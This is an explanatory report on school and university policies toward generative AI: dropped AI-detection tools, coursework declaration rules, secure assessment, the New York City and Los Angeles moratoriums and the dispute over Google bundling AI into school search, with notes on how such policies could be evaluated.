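Most of the well-documented decisions about AI detectors come from universities, and many concern Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker they already used. In 2023 Turnitin added an AI detector and claimed that it wrongly flagged 1% of honest papers. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) points out that the university had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% error rate could have meant about 750 false flags. Vanderbilt switched the detector off after several months of testing. Oregon State University did the same that September, also after months of testing, and its *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* lists false positives among the problems.

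Washington State University kept Turnitin's AI detector until February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026) cites data from the university's own disciplinary hearings as one reason for dropping it. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the cases about AI ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Instructors were bringing accusations they could not support, although some of the accused students may have broken the rules. Davis also describes growing anger and distress among students.

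Some staff disagreed with the decision. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a concern published by the WSU Faculty Senate, says that some courses can replace written assignments with in-person tests but others cannot. For the courses that cannot, the university had removed a source of evidence mid-semester without replacing it.

All three universities stopped using Turnitin's detector after seeing how it worked in practice. They could do so because they only had to switch off a feature or end a contract. Their experience does not rule out a more accurate detector. Both detectors and chatbots have changed since 2023, so a university that relies on its tests from that year, like one that never tested, does not know how well current detectors identify text from current chatbots.

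### Declared use

Exam bodies generally allow some AI in coursework if pupils declare it. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the main exam boards in England. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2023, revised April 2025) requires pupils who use AI as a source to name the tool and give the date. They must also keep an uneditable copy, such as a screenshot, of their questions and the tool's answers, and explain how they used the answers. They get no marks for anything that AI did in place of their own work.

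Teachers have to confirm that coursework is the pupil's own. JCQ suggests having pupils do part of it in class, checking drafts along the way, and talking briefly with pupils about the work. Detectors may form part of the evidence, but in *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), the regulator Ofqual tells exam boards not to base a decision on them alone. Penalties for pupils range from a warning to disqualification and a ban on entering exams for a set period.

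In one real case from the JCQ guidance, two A-level history pupils admitted using ChatGPT after their teacher noticed sections in an unfamiliar style. One claimed to have handed in a ChatGPT outline by mistake and was disqualified from the subject, while the other lost all marks for the coursework. In another case, a pupil on a business course who had found the teacher's help "too infrequent" argued that asking a chatbot was no different from asking a teacher. The school had warned the class about plagiarism but had never mentioned AI. The pupil still received no marks for the affected part.

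The IB also requires pupils to follow its academic integrity policy when they use AI. According to IB Mid-Atlantic's *AI Malpractice Scenarios*, pupils may use AI to find sources as long as they read them, but not to devise a project's research question, because choosing the question is part of the work. A teacher who doubts that a pupil has read the sources may question the pupil about them.

Declarations can reward dishonesty, because a pupil who admits that AI wrote a paragraph gets no marks for it but may get full marks by hiding it. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. A declaration still helps a pupil who wants to follow the rules, and it gives the teacher something to ask about. If a teacher suspects AI use, Ofqual's *SLT briefing pack* for school leaders recommends first asking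 the pupil to explain the work and how they did it.

JCQ has revised its rules in response to experience. AQA's *Updated JCQ guidance* (2024) says the first revision followed survey feedback and added the real cases and a section on marking. The feedback could show where the guidance was unclear, but not how much AI coursework was going undetected. Ofqual now advises exam boards to review how far their measures reduce the risk and whether those measures have harmed the assessment in other ways. Such reviews would come closer to a feedback loop, although the advice creates no new requirements.

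### Redesigned tasks

Teachers can also set work that chatbots do badly. JCQ suggests current and specific topics, because a model trained on older data may have little information about them. That advice has dated, as many chatbots can now search the web.

Rismanchian and colleagues suggest giving students more problems like the graph exercises, which seem to have kept them working without supervision. But they warn that such problems may lose this advantage, since newer models can read images and operate a web browser. In April 2025 the University of Sydney (2025) showed its staff examples of AI writing lab reports, completing quizzes and assisting students in online oral exams. A teacher can test a new task in a few minutes by giving it to a current chatbot, but would need to repeat the test whenever chatbots improve.

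Redesigning a task can also change what it measures. Ofqual gives the example of an exam board that removes internet access from a research project and so can no longer assess how well pupils search for information. It also says that live performances and physical objects are harder to fake with AI than essays or computer code. English departments, however, still have to assess pupils' writing.

Schools can also assess how pupils produce the work. *Catching the wrong students*, a commentary from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, recommends submission in stages and oral defences, and considers them fairer to international students than AI detection. On its own, submission in stages is fairly weak evidence that pupils did the work, because a chatbot can write a rough draft as easily as a finished essay. An oral defence is harder to fake if it takes place in person.

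### Secure assessment

Secure assessment means supervising pupils so that the assessor knows who or what did the work. Pupils might write in class, answer questions about their work in person, or sit an exam. The AP Calculus exam already does something similar with calculators, requiring them in some parts and forbidding them in others.

The University of Sydney has applied this idea across the whole institution. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* divides all assessed work into two "lanes". Secure assessments, which establish what students can do, take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. All other work, including essays written at home, is open. It is mainly for learning and feedback, and lecturers may not ban or restrict AI in it. A lecturer can combine the two by letting students prepare a presentation with AI and then questioning them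 about it face to face.

The categories took effect in the second semester of 2025, and other Australian universities have adopted similar systems. The University of New England generally requires at least one secure task in each unit of study (UNE, 2026). The University of Newcastle planned to have secure methods in all its courses by 2026.

Supervision is expensive. In 2024 University of Sydney students made over 2.2 million submissions and sat about 220,000 exams and 67,000 tests during the semester. Supervising every piece of work would have required several times as many sittings. Invigilators would also have to look out for smart glasses, rings and earpieces. Because of the cost and intrusiveness, the university wants secure assessments at important points in a degree, without requiring every unit to provide them.

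Schools have an advantage because their pupils already spend most of the day in a supervised room. An English teacher could treat take-home essays as practice and base the grade on essays that pupils write in class, each of which would take one lesson. Oral questioning takes much longer. A teacher with five classes of 25 would need more than ten hours to question each pupil for five minutes.

Relying on supervised exams also limits what a school can assess. JCQ defends coursework because it lets pupils show skills that exams cannot test. An essay written in an hour, for example, does not show whether a pupil can investigate a question for a month and revise the argument. Ofqual accepts that exam boards may have to remove or replace an assessment, but only if no other measure would protect it. Rismanchian and colleagues worry that universal supervision would be hardest on the colleges with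 the least money.

Pupils may be able to use AI even in an exam room if the school has not set up its word processors correctly. JCQ warns schools about this with a case from GCSE religious studies, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. An examiner marking a typed script noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated language, and a detector gave a high probability of AI. The pupil denied using it, but the board concluded that AI had written answers during the exam and removed the marks for that paper.

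Unlike Washington State's decision to drop its detector, Sydney's reform was based on what AI could already do and on the need to guarantee that graduates have the skills their degrees certify. These are good reasons to change how a university tests students, but they do not show that students will learn more under the new system.

A secure exam gives teachers reliable evidence again, but does not make pupils practise. The Chinese pupils who used AI spent less time on homework and did worse in the exams, even though monthly closed-book exams and a future entrance exam in theory gave them a reason to do their own homework. A school that moves its grading into the classroom may have to move some of the practice there too.

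## New York City: a ban, a reversal and a moratorium

New York City first treated ChatGPT as a cheating problem. In January 2023 the school system blocked it on school networks and devices, adding it to a list of restricted sites that included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube, according to Education Week (2023). The block lasted about four months. That May David Banks, then head of the school system, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would work in a world where they needed to understand it. In October the city announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach, as Klein reported in *180 Degree Turn* (2023).

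The city blocked ChatGPT over fears of cheating, then unblocked it in the hope that AI would be useful. It apparently changed course without finding out how either policy affected pupils' work.

For almost three years after that, schools had no firm citywide policy. Many wrote their own rules, while others avoided the subject. Leonie Haimson, a parent campaigner who sat on an education department working group on AI, complained in December 2025 that officials would not even tell the group which AI products schools were using. Officials said they were compiling a list, Gothamist reported.

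### The traffic-light guidance

On 24 March 2026 a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by colour. It forbade red uses, such as having a chatbot assign grades or decide on discipline, and approved green ones, such as lesson planning. Most pupil use was yellow, which GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* explains as "proceed with caution". A teacher could therefore let ninth-graders get comments on their essays from a chatbot, but had little guidance on how to do it.

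The draft also postponed the hardest questions. The city planned to finish its guidance in four phases by June. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), a hostile commentary, pointed out that homework and cognitive offloading were still "under development". Samuels later described the department's initial attitude as "AI is here; we need to kind of figure it out."

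Schools were already using AI in many ways. The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026) describes a program in Brooklyn that helped pupils pronounce words, high-school pupils in Queens who asked Gemini how to improve their essays, and a robotics class in the Bronx that consulted an AI tool before 3D-printing parts.

### The parents' campaign

Parents held a rally on 16 April, and by late May more than 3,000 people had signed a petition for a two-year moratorium. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's open letter, *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, said the ban on phones in schools had come ten years too late and urged the city not to make the same mistake with AI. Under pressure, the city shelved its plans for a high school focused on AI.

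The consultation on the draft closed on 8 May with more than 6,000 comments, 48% of them from educators and 42% from parents. Later that month Samuels told an audience at Bank Street College of Education, "We missed the mark". According to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026), Samuels had expected families to be afraid of AI but found that they were angry and distrusted both the school system's data security and the companies selling it software.

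At the same event, the college's president, Shael Polakow-Suransky, gave a more specific reason for concern. Polakow-Suransky had watched pupils in a Bronx classroom use an AI tutor to convert fractions to decimals. Many eventually got the right answers, but few seemed to understand what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to spend much time with any of them. This was a single class visit, but the city could have collected such observations systematically.

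GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported that 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause on 9 June. Their letter, published by the campaign group Class Size Matters (2026), mentioned the petition for a two-year pause but set no fixed period, asking for the pause to last until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails" with the public and experts. The members cited a state audit of the school system's privacy practices and more than 100 breaches of pupils' data in recent years. They also complained that the department was encouraging teachers to assign Gemini, which prompted children as young as third grade to use AI when they wrote or drew.

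Later in June, officials postponed the final guidance, citing a "shifting national conversation", according to Chalkbeat. In July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026). On 2 September, eight days before the school year began, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium.

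*What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), a Vital City essay by a researcher who has studied education technology at Harvard and MIT, argues that nothing in the science had changed since March, but "the vibe shifted". Campaigners would partly agree, as Hidalgo (2026) reports in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic-technology group BetaNYC, that the parent organiser Kelly Clancy credited the policy to parents who spoke out.

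Public schools have good reason to listen to parents. The city ultimately received about 6,500 comments, from which it could learn what people thought of AI in schools but very little about how AI was affecting learning.

### The rules for 2026–27

The moratorium bars software with student-facing generative AI from the city's classes for two-year-olds through grade 8. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are not allowed in any grade. According to Hidalgo, general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are not allowed in any grade either.

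High-school pupils must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and risks, and its proper use. Beyond that, they may use generative AI only in career programmes that need it, such as computer science, or in one of the five pilots. Pupils in these programmes or pilots must take a longer AI course.

The city makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. For example, a pupil with cerebral palsy may type with eye-tracking software, and a newly arrived pupil may use a translation app to talk to a teacher. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) adds that the required computer-based reading and maths tests are exempt.

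Teachers may use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate material and draft messages. They may not use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide whether a pupil moves up a grade or graduates. Qualified staff must write special education plans and provide counselling themselves.

At most 50,000 pupils, about 17% of those in high school, can join the pilots. Each school may have up to five pilot classes, and each pupil may join only one pilot. The table combines the policy from New York City Public Schools with the descriptions in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

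| Pilot | What pupils do | Expected use per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence | One activity of 10–15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI output for bias and poor reasoning | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
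| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to community problems | One class period a week for a semester |

Mamdani told reporters that "none of these programs are chatbots", but Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some of them include chatbots that help with reading, maths and grammar. Vital City also describes Playlab as a way for pupils to build apps and talk directly to chatbots that run on models such as Claude and Gemini. The pilots do put the chatbots in a teacher-controlled setting, which may be what Mamdani meant.

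The city limited screen use at the same time. Pupils up to grade 2 should not use individual devices. For older pupils, the city recommends a daily limit of 30 minutes from grade 3 and 45 minutes from grade 6 until the end of middle school.

### The arguments over the moratorium

Mayor Mamdani and Samuels argued that young children learn by struggling with problems and talking to other people, and that AI can remove both. Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use safely but a 16-year-old can learn to use. He also said that the only studies showing benefits in elementary and middle school were paid for by companies that stood to profit.

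Mamdani put the burden of proof on those who want AI in classrooms, much as the Wingspread Statement would. But the city did not apply the same standard to the high-school pilots. Its published criteria for choosing the five tools cover privacy, whether pupils do their own thinking, and how teachers and pupils can use the tools. They do not include independent evidence that pupils learn more.

Some campaigners therefore think the city stopped too early. The coalition that wanted a two-year moratorium called the policy a step in the right direction but objected to the pilots. Clancy told Gould that the pilots were a "gift" to the technology industry and that the city should remove them. Haimson raised further objections in October in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools* (2026).

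Others thought the city had gone too far. Richard Buery, head of the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, said a blanket ban through middle school was "not the right call", because educators were already using such tools to give pupils faster feedback and to make lessons that parents could use at home. The ban still lets teachers prepare lessons with AI, so his objection is stronger for feedback that pupils get directly from software. Tech:NYC, an industry group, supported the safeguards but wanted high-school pupils to have more than an hour a week with AI career tools in future.

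The Vital City article mostly accepts the limits for young children, who have plenty to learn without AI, but would have every older high-school pupil do an intensive, teacher-guided project with a leading AI model. It concedes that this view is not really based on science either.

The disagreement over high school is partly about what pupils should learn. A school that wants better essays can compare essays, but essay marks are a poor measure of a chatbot project meant to help pupils understand a technology they will meet at work and as voters.

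### Putting it into practice

The city said it would disable the AI features of 38 programs, or drop a program where that was impossible. At first it did not name them. Chalkbeat obtained the list in October, after more than a month of requests (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). It included widely used reading and maths courses and a chatbot that the education department had developed. Several companies said their products did not use the kind of AI the city had banned and that they did not know why they were on the list. A few had switched off the AI features and received permission to continue.

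There may be more such programs, because companies add AI to existing products through updates. Samuels told vendors that they must inform the city when they do this. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, told Education Week (2026) that it is very difficult, and maybe impossible, to turn off generative AI for whole schools. In November Google said that schools that banned AI would lose access to its search engine, and Mamdani called this an attempt to force AI into public schools (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*).

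Officials also had no clear way to enforce the ban inside classrooms. Mamdani said the city trusted its teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, objected that teachers would have to work out afterwards whether their software complied with the policy, and wanted the city to deal with the companies first. The education department added a central review for software purchases under $25,000, which may catch new products but not a chatbot added to existing software in an update.

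The policy offers even less on homework. Asked about pupils who cheat with AI at home, Samuels promised more support for teachers and said that conversations with parents mattered. The department treats such cheating like plagiarism, with punishments up to suspension, but teachers told Gothamist that AI use was hard to prove.

### The moratorium as a feedback loop

The city describes the year as an experiment. Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one", and Mamdani said the city would evaluate each pilot and decide afterwards what to change. An article in Vital City calls this the most important part of the policy and urges other districts to copy it. The quality of the experiment depends on whether it has the four parts of a feedback loop: a measurement, someone to read it, a rule for acting on it, and the ability to reverse course.

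Measurement is the least developed part. New York City Public Schools says that it "is developing a limited evaluation plan for the pilots", and it had not yet chosen the pilot schools when the school year began. It also lacked a good baseline for the lower grades. Officials admitted in the summer that they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they refused to release the results of a survey on the subject. News coverage since October has concentrated on the barred products and the dispute with Google, with little on how the pilots are going.

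Vital City suggests how the city could evaluate Quill. Observers would first check whether pupils use it for 15 minutes a week, and whether they are thinking or just clicking. Researchers would then compare reading scores in classes that use Quill with scores in similar classes that don't. Teachers who have set the same assignment for years could also compare essays from 2023 with essays from 2027.

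All of these checks are inexpensive, but the comparison with similar classes could mislead because high schools apply to join a pilot, and those that do may have keener teachers than the others. If more schools apply for Quill than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and also test pupils at the schools that were not chosen. The city has said instead that it will review applications case by case.

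The effects may also be small. A pupil who uses Quill for 15 minutes in every week of a 36-week school year gets nine hours of it. Suppose that this raises reading scores by 0.05 standard deviations, about a quarter of a year's learning by the OECD's rough rule. Researchers who assigned individual pupils by lot and wanted an 80% chance of detecting that gain would need this many in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

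The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of finding a real effect. The number of pupils needed would be higher in practice because whole classes use Quill together and classmates share a teacher, although accounting for earlier test scores would reduce it. If the 50,000 places were filled and divided evenly, each pilot would have 10,000 pupils. New York is one of the few school systems large enough to attempt such a trial, but a small or hurried trial could easily miss a real benefit or harm.

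The city's new Technology in Schools Coalition will assess the moratorium and the pilots and publish recommendations in April 2027. It includes pupils, educators, parents, politicians, union representatives and experts, and their views vary. One member is a state legislator who introduced a bill similar to the moratorium, and another is the head of Tech:NYC. Publishing in April leaves time to plan for September, but the coalition will have to report without end-of-year results.

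No published rule connects those results to a decision. Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the policy if it found that it needed to. That leaves the coalition free to recommend almost anything on almost any evidence. The city could avoid this by publishing beforehand what it will measure and which results would lead it to end, continue or expand each pilot. Vital City wants the city to publish the outcomes, the data it will collect, its research partners and its plans for using the findings.

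The policy's greatest strength is that it is easy to reverse. The moratorium covers one school year, the pilots involve few pupils for short periods, and the city has already changed course twice, dropping its 2023 block after four months and its March guidance after less than six. A school system that changes policy this quickly will probably not keep a bad one for long, but without good measurements it may also replace a good one.

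### What a year without AI can reveal

Another problem with the moratorium as an experiment is that it covers every pupil up to grade 8. If reading scores rise in 2027, the city will have no comparison group of similar pupils who kept using AI. It could compare the scores with those from 2026, but it does not know how much pupils used AI that year, and it introduced the screen limits at the same time as the moratorium. A rise might come from less AI, less screen time, a better reading course or an easier test.

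A comparison within the city would work better. Amira, an AI program that listens to children read aloud and gives them feedback, was in use at 222 schools before the city decided to turn off its AI features. Researchers could compare the change in reading scores at those schools with the change at similar schools that had never used Amira. Suppose the average score fell from 60 to 59 in the Amira schools and rose from 60 to 62 in the others:

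$$(59 - 60) - (62 - 60) = -3$$

The result would suggest that losing the AI tutor lowered pupils' scores by three points. The screen limits apply to both groups, so they should affect this comparison much less than they would a comparison between years. Researchers would still have to check that scores in the two groups were moving in parallel before the ban, and find out what the Amira schools used instead.

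This would measure the effect of removing one reading tutor, not the effect of a general chatbot on a 13-year-old's essays. The moratorium can reveal little about how chatbots affect essays, since pupils can still use them at home. Because no class in those grades will be using the tools, the city would also have to look elsewhere for the independent evidence of benefit that Mamdani says is missing.

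The city could have let a few middle schools, chosen at random, keep one approved tool. Robert Carroll, the legislator on the coalition, gave a reason not to when he said that early education should not involve "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". That objection is strongest for the youngest children and for untested tools. It is weaker for a program that hundreds of schools were already using, because their pupils were already part of an experiment whose results nobody was recording. If the city loosens the moratorium in 2027, it could start with a few randomly chosen schools and compare them with the rest.

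## Los Angeles: a district's block and Google's terms

New York's moratorium ran into trouble because companies add AI to software schools already use. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, has the same problem, mostly with Google. Since 2022 the district has blocked ChatGPT, launched its own chatbot, lost it, and then banned pupils from using any chatbot. Suppliers' decisions have affected the results about as much as the district's own.

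### A block, then a chatbot called Ed

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks before New York did. The district said it wanted to protect academic honesty while it assessed the risks and benefits. By August 2023, as Mills Rodrigo recounts, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho was looking into a more permissive policy.

In March 2024 the district launched Ed, a chatbot with a cartoon sun for a face. Carvalho presented it as a personal assistant for pupils. It answered pupils' and parents' questions about topics such as grades and attendance, and pointed pupils to learning software. The supplier was AllHere, a small Boston company that began by sending automated text messages to reduce absences. Its contract was worth up to $6 million over five years.

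About three months after the launch, AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had already paid about $3 million. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the chatbot handled pupils' data in ways that broke the district's privacy rules. That November, federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors by inflating its revenue and customer list.

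Ed ended because its supplier, AllHere, failed before the district could have learned much about whether Ed helped pupils. A regulate-first review of privacy and learning might have caught the alleged privacy problems, but it would not have shown that AllHere was about to collapse. That would have required examining the company's finances, which prosecutors say its founder had lied about to investors. Starting with a few schools and a one-year contract would have limited the loss even if nobody had foreseen the collapse.

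### The 2026 moratorium

On 2 September 2026, hours after New York announced its moratorium, Los Angeles announced its own. For one year, pupils may not use generative AI on district devices. The rule covers every grade, whereas New York's stops at grade 8.

The decision surprised even some district officials, according to Mills Rodrigo. The district had restricted screen time earlier in the summer but had not issued specific rules on AI. Members of Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group, had come to a meeting of the school board's AI committee to ask for restrictions, and had to change their speeches to thanks as they spoke.

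Reports differ on how many pupils the district has. Mills Rodrigo gives an estimate of 378,000 pupils under the moratorium. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, an Associated Press report by Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), puts total enrolment at half a million. The larger figure probably includes the roughly 100,000 pupils in Los Angeles's independent charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves. That would explain most of the gap. The smaller figure is the better guide to how many pupils the rule affects.

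The district said it would use the year to develop an AI policy. The moratorium therefore has a purpose and an end date, but the district could write the policy without measuring how the moratorium affects pupils' work.

### How blocking works and where it stops

American schools already had web filters because federal law requires them in return for subsidised internet access. A district can block AI at three points.

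| Where the district blocks AI | What the block covers | How a pupil can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| School Wi-Fi | Any device connected to it | Use a phone's mobile connection |
| Software on a school laptop | That laptop, at school or at home | Use another device |
| Settings on a school account | That account, on any device | Sign in with a personal account |

The district's Wi-Fi filter, the simplest of the controls, checks each website a pupil tries to open against a list and blocks any site on it. Software on the laptop does the same away from school. The account settings let the district switch off individual services, such as Google's Gemini chatbot, for everyone who signs in as a pupil.

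These controls don't cover pupils who use a family computer and a personal account at home. The district doesn't own the computer or pay for the connection, and it has no authority over what parents allow. The Common Sense Media survey showed that many teenagers who meet a school block switch to their own device. The moratorium therefore restricts pupils whose only computer is a school laptop more than classmates who can still have a chatbot write their essays on a laptop at home.

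Blocking also becomes harder when AI is part of a page that pupils need. ChatGPT has its own web address, so a filter can block it without affecting anything else. But Google often puts AI Overview, a summary, above the ordinary links on its search results page. Because the page is encrypted, a basic network filter can detect that a pupil is visiting Google but not what is on the page, so it has to block the whole page or none of it.

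To remove only the summary, a district needs a browser plug-in that finds and hides it after the page loads. Ortutay and colleagues report that Fairfax County, Virginia, is among the districts that have developed such plug-ins. These plug-ins may stop working whenever Google changes the page, so someone has to maintain them.

AI in search can do much of what the districts are trying to stop, such as completing homework. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that AI Overview and AI Mode, the chatbot inside search, also failed in all five categories of severe harm that the organisation checked. The failures included missing signs of suicide risk. About three-quarters of American teens and tweens use or come across AI summaries in search results, according to another Common Sense Media report cited in LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks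 Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

### Google's search condition

Google is the dominant supplier of technology to American schools. Its Chromebooks are the most widely used pupil laptops, and many schools set and collect work through Google Classroom. Google says 150 million pupils and teachers use Classroom worldwide.

In August 2026 Google opened Gemini in Classroom to pupils of all ages. Until then, only those aged 18 or over could use it. Pupils could use it to make flashcards and practice quizzes or to get help with maths and writing. Critics accused Google of switching the chatbot on for children without asking, though Education Week reported that it appeared only in districts that had already given pupils access to Gemini or a related tool. It stayed off wherever a district had turned it off.

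On 3 November Google changed its terms. From January, Google Search, Gemini and Gemini's related tools will be off for school pupils until an administrator turns them on. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced the change in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). After some confusion, the company clarified that a district could have Search without the separate Gemini chatbot, but Google offers no way to have Search without its built-in AI features, AI Overview and AI Mode.

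Google gave two reasons. Phillips wrote that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms", according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). Keeping Gemini off until a school asks for it does give schools more control than the August arrangement. Phillips also told The New York Times that search and AI are now "deeply integrated". If a school bans AI, its pupils will lose search and see a message saying that search isn't available. Phillips described the message as coming from their school.

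The second reason is weaker because schools are objecting to the summaries and the chatbot. Google may well also use AI to rank its results, and that could be difficult to remove, but schools aren't objecting to it. Fairfax can hide the summaries with a plug-in, so Google could presumably stop showing them to pupils. Hundreds of Google's own employees signed a petition in November asking the company to let schools turn off AI features while keeping search.

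Google has responded to worries about cheating with Guided Learning, a mode that takes pupils through a problem in steps before they reach an answer. It plans to make this mode the default in school search. Working in steps could be better for learning than getting a finished answer, but Ortutay and colleagues reported in late November that the feature was not yet available. Schools have to accept the January condition before they have had much chance to test the feature meant to make it safe.

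### The objections

Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, called Google's decision "bullying" and said that educational value, not shareholder value, should determine what pupils use. At a committee meeting on 13 November, Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, said Google was trying to "hold school districts hostage" and that the timing, two months after the moratoriums, was no coincidence (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). A critic of educational technology told Rogelberg that the decision made sense only from a "business angle" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). Senator Ed Markey said the decision put schools in an "impossible position" (CBS News, *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*).

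*Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had asked Google to explain its research in late October, before the announcement.

On 1 December, 39 Democrats in Congress asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026) quotes their concern that the company may be "using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products". The accusation has some basis, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But selling two products together is often legal, and regulators would have to establish whether doing so harms competition in this case. The lawmakers also wrote to Google's chief executive, asking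 the company to offer pupils search without AI and to explain how it protects their thinking and schoolwork from harm.

Parents from eight states sued Google the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). In *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), one of the legal groups behind the case says it wants a court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products. That goes much further than giving districts a choice, because if the parents won everything they asked for, a district could no longer test Gemini with ninth-graders even if it wanted to.

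### Los Angeles hides the summaries

Los Angeles had already turned off AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year, but the summaries still appeared. Members of Schools Beyond Screens raised the issue at the committee meeting on Friday 13 November, and the summaries were gone by Monday.

The district did not announce the block. The parents' group discovered it by asking families for videos of their children's screens, and the district then confirmed it. Officials later said they had "temporarily suspended" AI Overview so that pupils' experiences would be "age-appropriate and safe", but they have not said how long the suspension will last. Merod writes that the district reportedly used another company's app.

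Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told a committee that Los Angeles did not have to stay with Google. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," he said. The threat is credible for search, because pupils can learn to use another search engine in minutes, and some search engines, such as DuckDuckGo, let users switch off AI answers. The district would find it much harder to replace the laptops, the shared documents and the system through which teachers set work.

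In early December, Google's January condition was still in place, and the summaries were still off in Los Angeles. The district will soon have to choose between doing without Google Search and turning it on in Google's settings while continuing to hide the AI with other software. The second option will work only as long as that software keeps up with Google's changes.

### What bundling does to a rule or a trial

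When a supplier adds AI to a service that schools already depend on, an authority that regulates first can't review the AI beforehand. It has to remove the AI or give up the service. Los Angeles has enforced its rule on school laptops so far, but it has a large technology staff. A district with a single technician may accept whatever AI comes with search.

This also weakens the feedback loop, because a school may not be able to act fully on a trial, even when the result is clear. Suppose a high school lets ninth-graders use Gemini for a term, finds that their unaided essays have got worse, and turns it off. From January, its pupils can still get answers from AI Mode unless the school also gives up Google Search or finds a way to hide the AI.

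Bundling can also spoil the measurement. Suppose a chatbot lowers writing scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a district tests it in half of its schools. If 60% of the pupils in the other schools get the same help from AI in search, their average falls as well, and the gap between the groups shrinks:

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.08$$

Researchers would need about 2,450 pupils in each group to detect that gap, compared with about 390 if nobody in the comparison group used AI, according to the formula used above for New York's pilots. Chatbots at home cause the same problem, but a school knows about those, whereas it may not think to check its own search engine.

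The damage depends on how easily the school can replace the service. Collingridge's advice to keep several options open applies here. Kelanic could threaten to leave Google Search because other search engines exist and pupils' work isn't stored in it. If Google made AI a condition of using Classroom or its shared documents, the district would have to move hundreds of thousands of pupils and years of lessons before it could refuse.

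Ed's story shows that a supplier can also take away a tool that a school wants to keep. A district that has rebuilt its lessons around a chatbot needs a plan in case the company closes, raises the price or replaces the model.

### The teachers' union contract standards

Districts can try to settle such matters in their contracts. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, published standards for AI in schools that a district can add to an existing supplier contract. Microsoft adopted them about a week after the two moratoriums, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since adopted them too.

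Keierleber describes the main terms in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Microsoft may not use pupils' or teachers' data to train AI models. It may not offer companion-style chatbots designed to make users emotionally attached, and it must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it breaks the terms, the district can end the contract and seek damages. That makes the standards stronger than an ordinary company promise, but they protect only the districts that sign them. By early December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had told Microsoft they were interested.

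Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, presents the standards as a step companies should take until lawmakers catch up, and says AI should never undermine learning. Microsoft competes with Google for schools' business, so it has a commercial reason to look like the more careful supplier.

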